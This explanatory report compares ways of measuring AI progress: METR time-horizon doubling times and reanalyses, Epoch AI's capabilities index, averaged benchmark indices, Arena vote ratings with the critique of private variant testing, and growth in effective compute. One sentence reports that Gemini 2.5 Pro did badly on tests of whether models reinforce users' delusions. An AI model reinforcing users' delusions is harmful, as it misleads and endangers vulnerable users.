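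The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 comes from a suite that combines old and new tasks. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as more open-ended and estimated to take people far longer. Because the update changed the tasks and also covered newer models, the figure mixes two effects that the January comparison kept apart. It is shorter than the 131 days that METR gave for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, so whether the trend appears to have sped up during 2026 depends on the starting point. The starting point is an even bigger problem in a comparison with the original seven months, since that trend line began with GPT-2.

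The same news summary gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. That is roughly the doubling time on the new suite since 2023, but shorter than the March 2025 paper's headline figure of seven months.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Every version of the doubling time assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in a reanalysis published in October 2026, replacing METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their curve could rise steeply, rise slowly or stay flat as tasks got longer, but it could not fall, and it was the same for all the AIs. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, but these predicted no better than its standard method.

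Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version also lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve and allows related tasks to be hard or easy together. It treats repeated runs as partly redundant, which the evidence strongly supports. An AI gets the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length and luck. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of six different tasks.

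To compare the methods, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method on four groups and used it to predict the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their models beat the best version of METR's method on all 12.

The spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold rise in the horizon is easier there than at longer horizons. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is estimated to succeed only slightly more often than one with a 4-minute horizon, whether the task takes people 15 seconds or 16 hours. Comparing horizons in this range is therefore a poor way to judge how far apart two models are.

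The improvement in prediction came mostly from GPT-4-era models, whose METR horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. Most comparisons for single AIs are too uncertain to show which method is better, and the new method's advantage is clear only across all 26 AIs together.

GPT-4, the starting point for the trend since 2023, sits at the lower end of the flat stretch. A model with slightly more ability could jump across the stretch and appear to have made several doublings of progress, which would undermine the recent doubling times. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence that largely answers this worry. Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, in logits, without translating it into minutes. When they rescaled and shifted these abilities to fit METR's logarithmic chart, the points matched METR's horizons almost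 exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The abilities were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were.

If METR's straight-line assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, its time horizon is not exactly the length of task that an AI can do half the time. The estimate can still be a good measure of ability, because it uses the AI's results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only about 4 of the suite's 17 doublings in task length. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that calling the estimate a time horizon would then be wrong, though it may still be valuable.

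This mostly supports the doubling time. Each doubling on METR's chart corresponds to a nearly constant step in ability on these tasks, even where "minutes" is a misleading label. Both estimates use the same tasks and runs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and a suite with different tasks could order or space the models differently. The estimates would also have disagreed if the spline had been further from a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring another flat or steep stretch. The tasks in their data stop at 30 hours, so their check doesn't cover the much longer tasks behind METR's 3.6-month doubling time.

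### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, whereas the November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler accounts for uncertainty in those times throughout the procedure. The uncertainty has three sources: tasks with only a few successful attempts, failed attempts that METR leaves out, and tasks that no tester completed.

Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, as one would expect if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. It also made the already wide confidence intervals 14% wider. But the doubling times changed by less than 10%, even when a systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

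The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR had enough human completions to measure the length of only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the others. On the new suite, it put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Its estimate for the same model was 289 minutes on the old suite, and it later published a third estimate of 293 minutes.

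Estimates of the doubling time can be more reliable than estimates of the time horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. It does change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves that date by about eight months if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and by a little over four months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

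Even an error in a single model's horizon has a limited effect on the trend. If Opus 4.5's real horizon was 729 minutes, the upper end of METR's interval, METR's estimate would be too low by a factor of 2.3. The distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would grow from 6.5 doublings to 7.7, so a line through those two models would be 18% steeper. METR's trend line would change by less, because it is also fitted to the models in between.

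This protection fails when the error grows with task length. That would happen if stronger testers did the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Strong testers work faster, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. The true times would span more doublings than the recorded ones, and AI progress would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

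Recorded times from 1 minute to 17 hours span 10 doublings. If the testers on the longest tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those on the shortest, the usual difference between two people, the real span would be 11.2 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 117. Correcting for a gradual bias like this would shorten every doubling time in METR's January comparison by about the same proportion, so the bias can't explain why the rate since 2024 is so much faster than the rate since 2019. If the stronger testers worked only on tasks of several hours or more, the bias would mainly affect recent models, and the real gap between the two rates would be larger than the measured one.

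## Composite indices and their points per year

METR can extend its scale by adding longer tasks, because it measures all tasks in the same unit, human working time. Most benchmarks have no common unit, so a model that scores 60% on school mathematics is very different from one that scores 60% on research problems. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and after that nearly every new model gets nearly full marks. A benchmark hard enough for current models doesn't distinguish between weak ones. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Measuring a trend over many years therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

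### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

Putting benchmarks on a common scale depends on models tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a new benchmark, and neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If the two benchmarks separate models equally sharply, the third model's ability is 2 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 logits below the new one's. The new model is then 4 logits more capable than the old model.

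The ECI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, using the two-parameter equation from the section on log-odds:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope (its discrimination), and σ is the logistic curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of programming tests, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

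| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated these numbers using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. The fitting procedure starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The paper left out models with three or fewer scores because so few scores connect them only weakly to the other models.

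The scores determine only relative positions, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 0.84 gap between them on the paper's scale is 20 points on the index, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points.

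Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fitting method in November 2026 but kept the equation and the two anchors. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) give better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the switch. The method assumes that scores scatter around the expected value but never reach exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first trims perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. This sensitivity is expected because the logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so trimming to 99.99% would raise a model's estimate more than trimming to 99.9% does. The choice affects the newest models most because they get the most perfect scores.

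### Fourteen points a year

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The Rosetta paper, using data from 2023 to late 2025, found a rise of 0.55 of its own units a year, or about 13 index points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 16. The record went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that the latest record is above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra.

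The slopes in the table convert a year's progress into score changes on particular tests. A year's gain of 14 points, multiplied by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, is 2.9 logits, enough to take a model from 50% to 95%. On WeirdML, the same 14 points are 1.1 logits, which takes a model from 50% to 75%.

Epoch AI anchors the index by fixing a 20-point gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two models came out 413 days apart, so the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them, and will do so in every future version. All other rates are relative to that one, and 14 points a year is about 80% of it. If new data showed that the two models were closer in capability than Epoch AI had thought, the gap between them would stay at 20 points and the other gaps would widen.

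A model's score can change whenever Epoch AI refits the index, even if nobody has retested the model. Epoch AI's table from before the November change put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126. Globaia, a public dashboard built on Epoch AI's data, lists that version at 122 and the current record at 174. The refit may explain the difference, but the older table also lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 122, so the dashboard may be showing that version's score by mistake. The rise to 174 averages 13.1 points a year if GPT-4 started at 126, and 14.2 if it started at 122. A reliable rate requires both scores to come from the same version of the index.

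The scores are also uncertain within one version. Claude Fable 5, which held the record from June 2026, had a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Those 7 points equal more than five months of progress at the current rate.

### Converting points into doublings

When the index was new, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The Rosetta paper's formula gives nearly the same answer. It fits a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and the result is

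time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

1. The horizon doubles when 3.69 × C rises by ln 2, or 0.69, so C has to rise by 0.19.
2. One unit of C is about 24 index points.
3. A doubling is therefore worth about 4.5 points.

With a conversion rate, any number of points a year can be expressed as a doubling time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. The last row of the table covers the fifteen months from GPT-5, which scored 150, to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

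| Index points per year | Doubling time at 5 points per doubling | Doubling time at 4 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| 14 (since September 2024) | 4.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 19 (GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2) | 3.2 months | 2.5 months |

At 5 points per doubling, the first two rows look very similar to METR's results. METR's long-run doubling time is about seven months, and its doubling time for models since 2023 on the January 2026 suite is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

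This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the two figures cover different periods. METR's 131-day doubling time covers 2023 onward, while the 14 points a year covers September 2024 onward. METR's doubling times from 2024 onward are shorter, at 89 to 109 days.

The bigger problem is that the conversion rate was calculated from the same models it is used to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 index points apart, and 4.7 doublings apart on METR's old suite, which makes 5.1 points per doubling. Dividing the 24 points by 5.1 gives back 4.7 doublings, and therefore METR's doubling time, as it would for any index on which GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.

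How closely the models follow the line does count as evidence. The Rosetta paper fitted the line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested, kept the rest for checking, and reports an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. The index does not include METR's own suite, so the two measures share models but not tests. But the errors are sizeable. The formula gives horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5, a 48-fold increase, whereas METR measured 5.4 and 138, a 26-fold increase. Any two measures that rise with release date would also show some correlation.

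Later models provide a fairer test, because they weren't available when Epoch AI worked out the figure of 5 points per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score 150, so their horizons should be the same, but METR estimates 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 214 for GPT-5. Opus 4.6 scores 155, so its horizon should be one doubling longer than GPT-5's, but at 719 minutes it is 1.7 doublings longer. Measurement noise could account for much of this, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide. Specialisation is another likely cause. The Rosetta paper found that Claude models tended to do better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did the reverse. METR's tasks are mostly software, so they should favour Claude too.

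METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. At 5 points per doubling, the index should be rising by almost 17 points a year, not 14. A rate of 4.2 points per doubling would remove the discrepancy, and METR's January suite gives some independent support for a lower rate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 5.9 doublings apart on that suite instead of 4.7, which makes 4 points per doubling. The 5-point rate may therefore apply only to METR's old tasks. Alternatively, the index itself may have sped up, as the last row of the table suggests, in which case the 5-point rate still works and gives a doubling time of 3.2 months. One record-breaking model isn't enough to settle which explanation is right. GPT-4's score is also too uncertain to help, since its 90% interval of 121 to 130 allows anything from 3.4 to 5 points per doubling on the January suite. A rough rule of 4 to 5 points per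 doubling can distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, but not from a 3.6-month one.

### Objections to a stitched scale

The spacing of models on the index depends on the assumed curve, as it does for time horizons. The Rosetta paper used a logistic curve and also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On the logistic curve, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are about equally long, but on the straight line the first is more than three times as long as the second. The two fitted the scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

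This probably matters little for a model that scores in the middle range on several benchmarks, because the logistic curve is nearly straight there. It matters more for a model that scores close to the maximum on most of its tests, because its position then depends on the shape of the curve near 100%. This can happen with frontier models. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal version of the index were below the level of its Claude Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in the model's score.

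Designers of school tests face a similar problem in vertical scaling, which puts tests for seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds on one scale by linking each year's test to the next through shared questions or pupils. Depending on the method, older pupils appear to improve more slowly or faster than younger ones, and there is little outside evidence to show which is true. School testing has thousands of pupils and hundreds of questions, while the ECI has a couple of hundred models and, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, 41 benchmarks, each treated as a single question.

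The slopes could stretch the index's scale. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 30% to 70%, a gain of 1.7 logits. If the benchmark's slope is 0.08, that is 21 index points, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. If the slope is 0.21, it is 8 points, or about seven months. The procedure has to estimate a new benchmark's slope from the few models that have taken the test, most of which have low scores. The Rosetta paper warns that, for this reason, it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

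One comparison in the paper shows how hard the result is to check. On the paper's scale, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1, yet many people found the step to GPT-4 more impressive. The paper suggests that users noticed the later gain less because it came through many intermediate models, and that the data on early models are sparse. A scale that compresses the early years would also produce these numbers.

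Epoch AI's selection criteria reinforce the habit of choosing benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning that today's models haven't mastered them. If designers respond to reasoning models by writing many more mathematics and coding problems, the index shifts towards what the newest models do best and rises faster than it would have with the old mix of benchmarks. The fit can't reveal this because it uses only the scores.

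The Rosetta paper tested the effect of its choice of benchmarks in two ways. It first dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or about 10 to 15 index points. So the trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, but random samples from a biased collection tend to share its bias. It then compared benchmarks that leading AI companies report in their own publications with ones they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is about 3 index points or two and a half months of progress, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is decent evidence against large-scale gaming of particular tests. It doesn't show whether both groups favor the same skills, and the paper says its collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning.

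Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point jump on its scale should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. It considers the absolute slope of the trend meaningless and only changes in the slope informative. To guard against companies publishing only their best results, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. It still thinks developers of open-weight models may tune for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

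The equal-jumps claim is true in the narrow sense that ten points add 2.1 logits on ARC-AGI wherever the model starts. Calling those jumps "equally impressive" requires the further assumption that logits on benchmarks measure capability evenly, which the critics dispute. Epoch AI has also found that a high score can coexist with obvious weaknesses. It tried six models on its own staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

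### Indices that average percentages

A simpler kind of index takes a weighted average of a model's percentage scores on a fixed set of tests. The best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with a score of 65. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and neither kind of index adjusts its scores for time or money spent.

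Averages are easy to understand and need no assumed curve, but they can't go above 100, and measured progress slows as scores approach that limit. The usual remedy is to periodically replace the easiest tests with harder ones, which changes the average's growth rate as well as its level. In the invented example below, a model improves by 1.4 logits on every test over one year, which is 14 ECI points if each test has a slope of 0.1. The old average uses tests A to D, and the new one drops A and B and adds E and F.

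| Test | Score at start | Score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A (old version only) | 95% | 99% |
| B (old version only) | 90% | 97% |
| C (both versions) | 80% | 94% |
| D (both versions) | 35% | 69% |
| E (new version only) | 20% | 50% |
| F (new version only) | 10% | 31% |
| **Average of A to D** | **75** | **90** |
| **Average of C to F** | **36** | **61** |

The same improvement adds 15 points on the old version and 25 on the new one. Joining the two series without adjustment would make the model appear to fall from 75 to 61. An index fitted like the ECI would rise by 14 points on either set of tests, as long as the logistic curve was right and the slopes were accurate. This consistency is the main advantage Epoch AI gets from its extra assumptions.

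Retesting the older models on the new suite removes the sudden drop, but the trend is still distorted. Models from several years ago score close to zero on the hardest tests, so the differences between them almost vanish and the early trend flattens. The recent trend looks steep because newer models score in the middle range. Rebuilding an average around current models therefore tends to make progress appear to accelerate, even when each model improved on the last by the same number of logits.

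## Arena ratings and rating points per year

Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, relies on visitors' votes rather than the steady supply of new benchmarks that an index like the ECI needs. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or a tie before the site reveals the models' names. A team from the research group LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 (LMSYS, 2024), and it later became LMArena and then Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

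### From votes to ratings

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every match. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all the votes at once, because it gave steadier ratings and more precise confidence intervals. Bradley–Terry assumes that a competitor's strength never changes, which is more reasonable for a finished AI model than for a chess player. Arena calls its choice of unit and zero point purely cosmetic.

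Every refit can change every rating. On the web development leaderboard, MiniMax M3 fell from 1,528 to 1,505 between 5 and 19 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 entered at the top. Text ratings seem steadier. Gemini 3 Pro led the text leaderboard with 1,489 in early 2026, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards*. It now ranks 24th, and models close to that rank were rated 1,482 to 1,487 in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a copy of the October ratings. The zero point of the text ratings has therefore probably drifted by no more than a few points in the past year.

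The fit for the default text leaderboard also includes style control, which adds terms for features such as an answer's length and formatting so that models get less credit for presentation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several other corrections. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to matches between models that are rarely paired. Since May 2026, it has also corrected for two biases it noticed in votes from a new source: voters favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

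### The text leaderboard has slowed

The table combines top text ratings from several sources. The first figure comes from Arena's account of its full leaderboard history. The next two are points on a trend line that rises by 159 points a year. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* takes this line from an earlier forecasting paper. The October 2025 figure is from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, and the rest are from BestHub, LLM Reference and Arena.

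| Date | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | just over 1,000 | average of the top five |
| January 2024 | 1,151 | trend line |
| January 2025 | 1,311 | trend line |
| Mid-October 2025 | 1,451 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Early 2026 | 1,489 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 22 October 2026 | 1,517 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 22 November 2026 | 1,527 | Gemini 4 Carbon |

The average rating of the top five models is less sensitive to a single outlier. It rose from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to 1,445 in October 2025, about 175 points a year. By 22 November 2026 it had reached 1,516, a rise of only about 65 points a year. If the old trend had continued, the frontier would have been at 1,612 by that date, 85 points above the actual leader.

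Gemini 3 Pro was the leader a year before Gemini 4 Carbon, today's leader. If Gemini 3 Pro's rating is now about 1,485, Gemini 4 Carbon is 42 points ahead and should win 56% of matches between the two, counting a tie as half a win. Given the confidence interval for Gemini 4 Carbon and the uncertainty about Gemini 3 Pro's exact rating, anything from 54% to 58% is plausible. At the earlier pace of 175 points a year, the expected win rate would have been 73%.

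If the leader's rating rose 42 points every year, each year's leader would win 56% of matches against the previous year's leader. That win rate does not measure how much more the newer model can do.

### Web development and coding

Visitors to the web development leaderboard compare websites and apps that the models have built. Its top rating was 1,476 in October 2025. The next month Arena moved the leaderboard to a new platform and kept the old one separate, so the two series can't be joined. On the new leaderboard, the top rating was 1,518 in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) of 16 December. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 1,567 on Arena's leaderboard of 5 June 2026, a rate of 105 points a year. Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 on Arena's leaderboard of 19 June 2026, which raises the rate since December to 268 points a year.

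Six months is a short period, and one model accounts for most of the difference between the two rates. Arena recalculated Fable 5's web development score in July, using only votes from 1 July onward, so its score may no longer be 1,654. But even the lower rate is well above the text leaderboard's.

Progress in coding is harder to track within the text leaderboard. The top model scored 1,563 in Arena's coding category on 14 May 2026 and 1,549 in its software and IT category on 22 November 2026. The two categories use different prompts, so the drop doesn't mean that coding got worse. Arena also redefined the coding category in October 2025, removing prompts that only looked like code. Gemini 3 Pro has fallen to 41st in software and IT, against 24th overall, which is some sign of faster progress in software, but ranks can't be converted into points per year.

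### Voters, prompts and the slope

The text ratings could flatten because most prompts have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Suppose each year's leader has a 200-point advantage over the previous year's leader on hard prompts, winning 76% of the time, and voters can't tell the two models apart on easy prompts. If 60% of prompts are easy, the new leader wins 60% of all matches, and its measured lead is 73 points. If the easy share grows to 80%, the measured lead falls to 36 points, even though the new leader's advantage on hard prompts is unchanged.

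Claude Fable 5's ratings fit this explanation. The model led Opus 4.7 by 87 points in web development in June, but by only 3 points in the November text ratings. This evidence is only suggestive, because Fable 5 could be better at building websites than at conversation. Arena also reports that harder prompts separate models more sharply. In November 2025 it introduced a category for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total.

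Another possibility is that votes reward persuasiveness rather than ability, as *What is LMArena actually measuring* suggests they may. The post notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1,455 when its release date predicted 1,384, and that it did badly on tests of whether models reinforce users' delusions. It also lists reasoning models and changes to Arena's method as possible causes of the high rating. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. Growing persuasiveness might explain why the 2025 models were above the trend line, but it can't easily explain why the current leader is so far below it unless persuasiveness has stopped improving.

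The mix of prompts has changed too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The votes Arena added in May 2026 come from conversations already under way and more often involve longer and harder prompts, coding and following instructions. A model that is good at the newly common prompts will gain points without any change in its abilities, unless Arena has already retired it. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and found that retiring one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was shifting, changed the final ranking of all four.

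### Private testing and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed critique of the arena. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on the Arena, which let some companies enter many anonymous variants of a model, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. The highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. The paper estimates this effect at about 100 points from 10 variants in one summary, but at about 50 points from 20 variants in its description of the simulation.

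The team also submitted pairs of models to the real Arena site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The other complaint was that companies get unequal amounts of arena data. Companies whose models take part receive the prompts that visitors type, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained three versions of a small model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts with another AI as judge, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The increase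 from 23.5% to 49.9% is equivalent to about 200 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, which suggests that the model had learned little beyond the arena's style of question.

Arena disputed much of this. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider, the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and ArenaHard involves no human votes. It estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said the critics had undercounted open models, and put their real share at 40.9%. The paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

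Arena's estimate of 11 points is about right for the gain from luck alone. LLM Reference lists Gemini 4 Carbon with 4,403 votes and a 95% interval of about 9 points either side, which implies a standard error of nearly 6 points at 3,000 votes. With that error, the top-rated of 50 identical models should be rated about 13 points too high. Arena's estimate doesn't cover companies that test variants that differ and keep the one voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage, because the chosen model really is better at winning votes, whether or not it is better at anything else. Arena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit of the site. The training result is weaker evidence, since it comes from one small model and an automated judge.

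Arena has since started marking the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. It also publishes a list of retired models and has released its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, still allows companies to test several private variants and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit and for every score to be published permanently.

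These problems affect the level of the ratings more than their rate of increase. If every year's leader got the same 11-point boost, the yearly gain would not change. If the boost appeared in only one year, it would make up about a quarter of a 42-point gain.

### Comparison with the index and the time horizon

For a while, Arena ratings and the other measures showed similar changes. In 2025, the reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had ratings 36 to 71 points above the old trend line. This roughly matches the faster rise that Epoch AI found in the ECI after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although Arena changed its method during the same period.

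The measures have since diverged. The ECI has kept rising at 14 points a year or faster, and METR's doubling time has shortened, while the text leaderboard has slowed to well under half its earlier pace. Rescaling the ratings could turn the slowdown into a speed-up, but it couldn't fix the disagreement over individual models. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest ECI score in this comparison, 19 points above Claude Opus 4.6, but the two are practically tied on the text leaderboard, at 1,502 and 1,503, so no conversion rate between ECI points and rating points can fit both results.

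The web development ratings are closer than the text ratings to the other measures. At about 100 Elo points per doubling, METR's 3.6-month doubling time would equal a gain of more than 300 points a year against METR's tasks. Ratings rose 105 to 268 points a year in web development and about 65 on the text leaderboard. The opponents differ, so the numbers need not match, but their order makes sense if ratings rise faster on tests that contain more difficult work.

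## Effective compute and its growth rate

Time horizons, indices and arena ratings all measure how well models perform. Effective compute measures what developers put into them. It starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers carry out to train a model. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute then adjusts for the quality of the methods and data:

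effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to an older method. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match its performance. This year's methods are then three times as efficient, and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to last year's methods. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

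Fogelson and colleagues write the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier as a product of three factors:

growth = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49×. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year, close to the 5× (90% interval 4–6×) that Epoch AI finds since 2020. The match is rough because the chip figure starts only in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports similar growth in company spending on compute, 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, though these totals cover more than training.

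*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year. It multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, then rounds the result down from 11.25. Epoch AI's newer hardware and spending figures, with the same 3× for algorithms, give about 16× a year, or a doubling every three months. Most of the uncertainty is in the algorithm factor. If algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3×, effective compute grows 52× a year and doubles every 2.1 months.

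### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Early estimates came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. For language models, the standard reference became *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and other researchers, which covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes a 2024 study's range of 2–6× a year, although Ho's recalculation on updated data widened the interval to 1.5–64×.

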